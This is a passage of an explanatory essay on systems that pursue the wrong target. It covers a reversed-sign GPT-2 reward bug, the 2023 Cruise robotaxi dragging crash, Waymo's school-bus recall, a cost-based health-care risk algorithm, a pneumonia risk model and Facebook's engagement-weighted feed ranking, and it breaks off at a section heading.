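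Neither of Redwood's checks would have caught the GPT-2 bug, because the reward code received the right text but reversed its score. The second check would catch this bug if the tester instead changed something that should affect the score. For example, replacing a cheerful continuation with an equally fluent but offensive one should lower the score, but in OpenAI's faulty code it would have raised it.

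## A misread collision and the wrong manoeuvre in the Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023

A driverless car constantly chooses short-term targets, such as keeping its lane, stopping or pulling over, based on what its sensors detect. If the software misreads the situation, a reasonable rule can produce the wrong target. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. It stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

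The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The fullest public account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and published with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), the internet law centre at Stanford University, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the annex is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, usefully combines the report's separate timelines into one.

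### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi had no passengers. It was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver, and both set off when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

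| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
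| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed fault triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

These distances and speeds are consistent with one another. At 18 to 19 mph, a car covers 21.5 feet in about 0.78 seconds. The 20-foot drag took seven seconds, an average of 2 mph, so the car must have been well below its peak speed of 7.7 mph for most of that time.

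Exponent calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman would have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point, which suggests that the robotaxi could have avoided her by reacting to the first collision, although Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It compared those paths with the robotaxi's own route, but did not account for a collision between the two. A human driver would probably not have stopped in time either, since people typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

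### Why pulling over was the wrong safe state

When a driverless car develops a fault or has a collision, it should reach a state in which a further crash is less likely. The industry calls this a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

The best way to stop depends on what has gone wrong. Cruise ranked its cars' faults by how well the car could still drive. A car with a moderate fault could pull over to a safe place, but one that had lost all its self-driving functions would stop quickly in its lane. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape with another car, because a car stopped in a lane blocks traffic and other drivers may hit it. But after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the person may be in front of the car or underneath it. Moving could then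 cause far worse injuries, so it is safer for the car to stay where it is, even if it blocks the lane.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software's response to a collision depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The frontal impact in this crash should have led to an emergency stop. The software recorded a side impact instead and selected an "outermost lane stop", which means stopping in the lane nearest the edge of the road.

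The software located an impact using the object's tracked position just before contact. Its tracking of the woman had become patchy within a second of the Nissan hitting her. By the time the robotaxi reached her, its body hid most of her from its lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses. They could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the robotaxi.

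This mistake alone would not necessarily have moved the car, which had already stopped in the outermost lane. But its digital map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software rejected the position and started moving the car to find another. The car would probably have stayed where it was if the software had located the impact correctly or the map had been right.

The software also failed to classify the woman consistently as a pedestrian, but Exponent rules this out as a cause of the second movement. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. It selected the wrong manoeuvre because it had located her incorrectly.

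Throughout the drag, a camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement, which caused one rear wheel's rotation to differ from that of the others and led the car's fault monitoring to stop it. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

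Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The design could still be dangerous, because the software was working as built when it chose and carried out the wrong manoeuvre.

### What the car recorded and who knew

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a three-second video to Cruise's remote-assistance contractors in Arizona. They connected to its live video and sound while it was already pulling over. One later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw the car moving to the side. Koopman infers that the remote team knew about the dragging almost immediately. The evidence for this is thin, because they could have seen the car move without knowing that somebody was underneath, and Quinn Emanuel never managed to interview those two contractors.

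A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the stopped vehicle and photographed the trail. His pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. The car's full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, had become available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., after all the car's other data had uploaded.

Meanwhile, Cruise's managers were focused on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had dragged the woman, and he sent the first company-wide message about it at 3:45 a.m. Senior leaders were discussing the dragging by about 6:30 a.m., but Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

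At 10:30 a.m. Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. Wood tried to play the full video, but his internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA learned of it from the copy of the video Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. The public first heard of the dragging from a Forbes article on 6 October, which quoted a San Francisco politician. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

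Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it criticised the company for assuming that a video needed no explanation. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that cause injury or property damage if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The reports must cover what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise's first two written reports on this crash left out the pull-over and the dragging. NHTSA learned of the crash through mandatory reporting, but it needed the video to discover the wrong manoeuvre.

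### A recall by software update

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, which gave his view some support. But because such accidents were so rare, ordinary driving was unlikely to expose the flaw, which Cruise said could appear after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. The software covered by the eventual recall dated back to October 2021.

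Cruise stopped its driverless service on 26 October. It spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar collisions before filing the recall on 7 November. The recall covered the software in 950 vehicles, all owned by Cruise and General Motors. Cruise updated the collision detection software and reported that, with the new version, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management.

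The recall report does not specify whether the update improved the detection of impacts or made the car stay stopped when it was unsure. The subsystem that Cruise updated both locates the impact and chooses the response. Better detection would help with this type of crash, while a more cautious rule would also protect people in collisions that the software misreads in other ways. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends such a rule, under which the car would wait for confirmation from remote staff before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

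### Waymo's recall over stopped school buses

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Alphabet, recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing school buses that had stopped for children. US drivers must normally wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, but in August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

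Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. That month, a television station in Atlanta also showed footage of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Media reports prompted the federal investigation, which opened on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses and documented 19 violations by late November. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked whether the company had stopped driving at school times, as the district wanted.

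Outside evidence matters because NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour. Similarly, when NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports from the company but relied on public reports for two cases in which cars had encroached on people in crosswalks.

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. The violations continued, and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after the update was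 complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

### Misreading the road and following a bad rule

One way to tell a perception error from a wrong target is to ask whether the software's rules would have produced the right behaviour if it had perceived the situation correctly. In the Cruise crash they would have, because the software would have recorded a frontal impact and made an emergency stop. The original error was therefore one of perception, and it produced a wrong target. For the next seven seconds the car's target was to reach the edge of the road, when the intended goal was to avoid further harm. Before the impact, the car had the right target, which was to avoid hitting anyone, but it braked late and failed to meet it.

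The same question also exposes a weakness in Cruise's rules. If the woman really had been at the side of the car, the software would still have treated her as a person it had just hit and driven off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have continued without investigating. A rule for choosing manoeuvres has to allow for likely misreadings, especially if one of the options can make an injury much worse.

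Waymo's case is closer to a bad rule. A faulty prediction triggered the error, but a car should wait for a stopped school bus even if it really is in the way. Waymo changed the car's priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranks staying still for a bus with its signals on.

A later incident in Austin looked much the same from outside but had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The rule to stop and check was sound, but the agent's answer was wrong. The remedy proposed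 after the Cruise crash, waiting for remote confirmation, therefore depends on what remote staff can see and how carefully they look.

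## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost. An unsuitable training label like this can affect millions of predictions while the usual performance figures look good. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

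### How patients qualified for extra care

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra support, such as a team of dedicated nurses and more appointments with primary care doctors. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals have to choose whom to enrol. Ideally they would pick the patients who would gain most, but nobody can observe how the same person would fare both with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs would gain most, and developers build algorithms to forecast those needs. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates cited by Obermeyer and colleagues.

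The algorithm in the study used a year of insurance claims for each patient, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its developers excluded race and trained it to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital used that prediction as a risk score. The programme automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctors and asked whether the programme would help.

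Cost was a reasonable choice of label. Insurers already record it in detail, whereas health has many dimensions and no single measure. Sicker people cost more on average, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was also normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

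The programmes reduce spending mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive treatment, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

### Equal need and unequal spending

Let n be a patient's need, counted as the number of chronic illnesses, and let k be the amount that each illness typically adds to the yearly bill for people in that patient's group. Spending is then

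C = k × n

A perfect forecast of cost gives each patient a score equal to their own cost, C. If the programme takes everyone with a score of at least T, a patient qualifies when n ≥ T/k. In a group with a smaller k, patients have to be sicker to qualify.

In an invented example, Ann and Beth have the same five chronic illnesses. Ann lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly. Her care costs $2,000 per illness, or $10,000 a year. Beth can rarely get time off work for appointments, so her care costs $1,400 per illness, or $7,000 a year. The algorithm forecasts both amounts exactly. The threshold for getting the extra nurses is $9,000, so Ann gets them and Beth doesn't. Beth would need seven illnesses to qualify, because six would cost $8,400.

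Better forecasting would not help Beth. A crude model might overestimate her costs and let her into the program by chance, but a perfect one would predict her low costs correctly and leave her out. Removing race from the data does not solve the problem either, because the insurance claims still include her low spending in past years, which is a good predictor of low spending next year.

The real gap was smaller than Beth's but large enough to matter. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients, and the gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest practical obstacles such as transport, work and child care, along with discrimination and lower trust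 in doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would be consistent with getting care late.

### Comparing patients with equal scores

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, using data from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and health records with diagnoses and laboratory results.

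Their main test was calibration. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if patients with equal scores have the same average outcome in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here E means the average. The equation can hold for one outcome and fail for another, so the researchers tested it with health as the outcome and then with cost.

| Patients with equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
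|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels, was 0.6 percentage points. Based on earlier long-term studies, the researchers calculate that this corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

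These health data were an independent measure, but because the score influenced who joined the programme, they could still have been misleading if the programme had greatly improved its members' health. The researchers ruled out a large effect.

Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same health-care costs, with Black patients costing slightly more. A developer who checked the cost forecasts separately by race would therefore have found no sign that they favoured white patients.

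To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. When a white patient above the threshold was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Training on a different label

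The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. They used two-thirds of their data for training and the rest for testing. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The table describes the 3% of test patients with the highest scores under each label.

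| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found patients who were both expensive and sick, so overall accuracy gives little reason to choose one over another. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Predicting chronic illness instead of total cost lowers the share of avoidable costs by only half a percentage point, so a hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies would lose very little by switching.

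The best of these models selected far fewer Black patients than the 46.5% in the simulation. The swaps relied on illnesses that doctors recorded during the year in question, which no model could have known in advance. The 46.5% therefore indicates the size of the disparity but overstates what a better label could achieve.

Doctors could have corrected the ranking, since they had extra information about their patients and a say in who joined. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic illnesses within each score band would have given 26.9%. Apparently, the doctors either followed the scores closely or had little room to do otherwise because of practical limits on enrolment.

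### Why the fault stayed hidden

The algorithm did well on the usual accuracy check, which compares predicted cost with actual cost, because it was trained to predict cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a later analysis of errors in health data, argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure, and that the model would have been cleared. That is likely if the check pools all patients, because cost and illness rise together. A check that compared the cost of equally sick Black and white patients would have exposed the gap between them.

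Companies keep their algorithms and data private, so such comparisons are rarely possible for outside researchers. They can often show that a system treats groups differently, but can only guess at the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs, the label and the patients' later health in one dataset. With the scores alone, they would have seen that Black patients scored slightly higher on average than white patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), which might have looked reassuring. The health records showed that Black patients' scores should have been higher still.

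The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer, which they do not name, until they had finished the analysis. They report that the manufacturer then repeated their work on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The company evidently had the data for this check all along, but it had no reason to run it as long as it judged the algorithm by cost.

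The researchers and the manufacturer next tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758 illnesses, a reduction of 84%. In 2019 they were still working on a version for general release, and the researchers were unpaid for this work.

This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem, but the 84% may overstate how well the repair worked. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the health part of the new label was a prediction of active chronic illnesses, so the count of chronic illnesses was no longer a fully independent measure. Laboratory results would have been a better test of the new version. Diagnoses are also a proxy, because a person who seldom sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. If Black patients had more undiagnosed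 illness, the original audit understated the gap, and a model trained on diagnoses would still rank some of them too low.

In a comment in *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that developers should map how such gaps arise before they build a model. For this algorithm, they would have to set out how ethnicity affects access to care and how access affects cost. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the same data usually fit several causal maps and developers need outside knowledge to choose between them. Comparing patients' health at equal scores requires less theory and can reveal a disparity even if nobody knows the cause.

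### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The cost algorithm underestimated the needs of patients who had received less care. An older medical project had a related problem, because patients who received more care appeared to be in less danger. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes this project, which began in the mid-1990s and aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients.

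The most accurate models were neural networks, which are very hard for people to interpret. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

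The researchers were also testing a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to the AAAS meeting abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team took this rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tended to seek care sooner.

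The label correctly recorded which patients had died given the care they received, but the hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without that care. A model that followed the pattern could have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma data, but had no good way to find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment, and a network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see its weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive.

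Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a more flexible kind of readable model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model gives each characteristic its own graph and adds the results:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs

Each f is a curve that a doctor can inspect. The pairs allow for combinations, such as cancer having a different effect at different ages. An extra point on the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. On the test patients the model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common method that is much harder to read. The differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate than the others on this task.

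The model's graph for asthma again showed lower risk. The model also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. A doctor can remove such a term by setting it to zero, or redraw it to show a higher risk. Choosing the new value takes judgement, because the data show little about what happens to such patients without treatment. Related characteristics such as wheezing might also reflect part of the same pattern, so one edit may not be enough.

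The comparison that exposed the cost algorithm would probably have missed the asthma error if it had used death as the outcome. At equal predicted risk, patients with and without asthma would have died at similar rates in the hospital's records, because the treatment affected both the records and the model. A doctor could spot the asthma rule because it contradicted medical knowledge. But a readable model might not have revealed the problem with cost, because its graphs would have shown that people with high past spending tend to have high future spending, which is true and unsurprising.

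Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the pneumonia model would suit a health insurer as it is but would need repair before anyone used it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under normal care, including the intensive care that asthma patients receive. Whether the model has the right target therefore depends on who is using it, even though its accuracy is the same.

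### Audits and US rules in 2025 and 2026

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives developers guidance on label choice. It uses the cost algorithm as its example of label bias and includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. However, there is no agreed quantitative method for routine bias checks of models already in use, according to the 2024 study *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*. A hospital can still make the comparison from the 2019 study, because it usually holds both the scores and the health records. But it has to choose its own measure of health, and another hospital may choose a different one.

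US law requires some checks, but they focus on a model's inputs. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes algorithms. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in AGORA, prohibits health-care organisations from discriminating through these tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose input variables measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk. In a letter about these duties, the Department of Health and Human Services suggests reading published research, using registries of AI tools and asking vendors which variables their tools use.

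The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so the duty to identify tools would probably have covered it. But a hospital that asked the vendor only about inputs would have learned that race was not among them, and might have been reassured. Asking what the algorithm predicted would have been more useful, but the duty does not mention that. A search of published research would now turn up the study, but such searches only help with faults that somebody has already found.

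The requirements took effect on 1 May 2025, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). Shortly before then, the American College of Radiology warned that changing policy priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. The court left the section on decision tools in place, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

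In July 2026, HHS also changed its regulations under a separate law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. It ended liability under those regulations for disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the law and encouraged decisions based on race. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence when investigating intentional discrimination.

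The developers of the cost algorithm left race out and apparently meant no harm, so an investigator looking for intent would find little, however large the gap in health at equal scores. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that HHS's change applies only to Title VI, so the ban on discriminatory decision tools under Section 1557 still stands. The ban's wording does not specify whether it covers a label that disadvantages one group by accident.

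## Engagement as a stand-in for value to the user in Facebook's feed

A social media company has no record of whether a post was worth somebody's time, so it can't check its feed the way a hospital can check a patient's risk score against health records. Instead, it relies mostly on engagement, meaning what people do with a post, such as liking, commenting on or sharing it. In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a new engagement measure called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), with the stated aim of bringing friends and family closer together. By the end of that year, its own researchers were warning that the feed rewarded outrage.

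### How the feed ranked posts

When a user opens the feed, the software estimates how likely that person is to take each of several actions on each available post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

The software learns the probabilities from past behaviour. People choose the weights, and so decide how many likes a comment is worth.

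Facebook does not publish the weights its feed gives to user actions, but in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to Congress and the SEC. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN) lists the points for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) gives different figures for event replies but the same figures for the other actions.

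The table ranks two invented posts with these weights. The percentages are the chances that one particular reader takes each action.

| Post | Like (1) | Emoji reaction (5) | Plain reshare (5) | Significant comment (30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 0% | 1% | 0.70 |
| An article about a political row | 5% | 6% | 2% | 4% | 1.65 |

If every action counted for one point, the photo would outscore the article by 0.25 to 0.17. With Facebook's weights, the article scores much higher than the photo, and 1.20 of its 1.65 points come from comments. The formula doesn't account for whether a comment is friendly.

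Facebook also reduced the points when the two people weren't friends, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If the article came from a stranger, it would score about 0.50, less than the photo. But if a friend had reshared it, the reader would presumably be interacting with that friend, and the article would keep all its points. The real system was far more complicated and used more than 10,000 signals to make its predictions.

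### Choosing the weights in a month

According to a December 2017 note quoted by Metz, the staff had a little over a month to set the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The staff also used results from experiments in which some posts received extra likes and others extra comments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting, which is not the same as what their readers would value.

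Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the research seemed limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. This is a serious gap, because people may well value a comment from a friend without valuing an argument under a news story, and both could earn 30 points. Facebook replied that a significant amount of research had gone into the measure and that it had tested three versions on some of its users before the launch.

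Facebook publicly presented the change as a sacrifice. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the new ranking would favour posts that started conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. He cited research that found passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

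Internally, staff also discussed the business risk that people might eventually stop using Facebook, as comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. The change worked in this respect. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users was mostly higher, while time on the platform fell as predicted. A later internal note, described by Metz, listed time spent looking at the feed among the measures that had improved, so the drop in time spent may have been temporary.

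### What Facebook's researchers found

The first bad sign came in the summer of 2018, when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. That November, a researcher found that links to the publisher BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and later found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. Other researchers noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

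Publishers and politicians had adapted to the new ranking, much as Goodhart's law would predict. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own tactics, and BuzzFeed, whose chief executive also complained about the ranking, had lost traffic. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

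Most of these findings are correlations or second-hand accounts. They are good evidence that divisive posts earned many points, but they don't measure how much less of this material people would have seen under the old ranking. A test of one part of the formula, "downstream MSI", comes closer. Downstream MSI raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. When staff reduced its influence for political and health posts, less false content spread. Facebook adopted that change in the spring of 2020.

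The staff also discovered that some existing safeguards could not work. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which was enough to bury an average post with a score of a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

### The weight of an angry reaction

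*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post story based on the Haugen documents, traces the weights Facebook's feed gave to five emoji reactions: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 each reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook lowered this to four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

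Facebook originally reasoned that a reaction took slightly more effort than a like, so the post must have made a stronger impression. But that impression could be negative. Zuckerberg had even encouraged people to use "angry" to show dislike, although each click made Facebook more likely to show them similar posts.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed cutting the weight given to these reactions that year, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat some emotions differently from others. Anger can also drive a protest against a corrupt government, which was an argument for caution. Later research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Appearances still played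 a part in the decision, and a document from July 2020 describes a discussion with "Comms", presumably the communications team, about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one document, users were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off with engagement after all. That is a fair reading for this one weight, but Facebook made other changes at about the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. The published accounts do not make clear whether the researchers separated the effects of these changes.

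Critics thought the Post had overstated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the newspaper of misinforming readers about the weights, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the other emoji reactions had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". According to the documents, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources. The headline therefore exaggerates how much anger shaped the feed as a whole. But the angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts, where their weight could still make a large difference. In the invented example, the article would still score well above the photo without any reaction points, because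 of its comments.

### Accident or business decision

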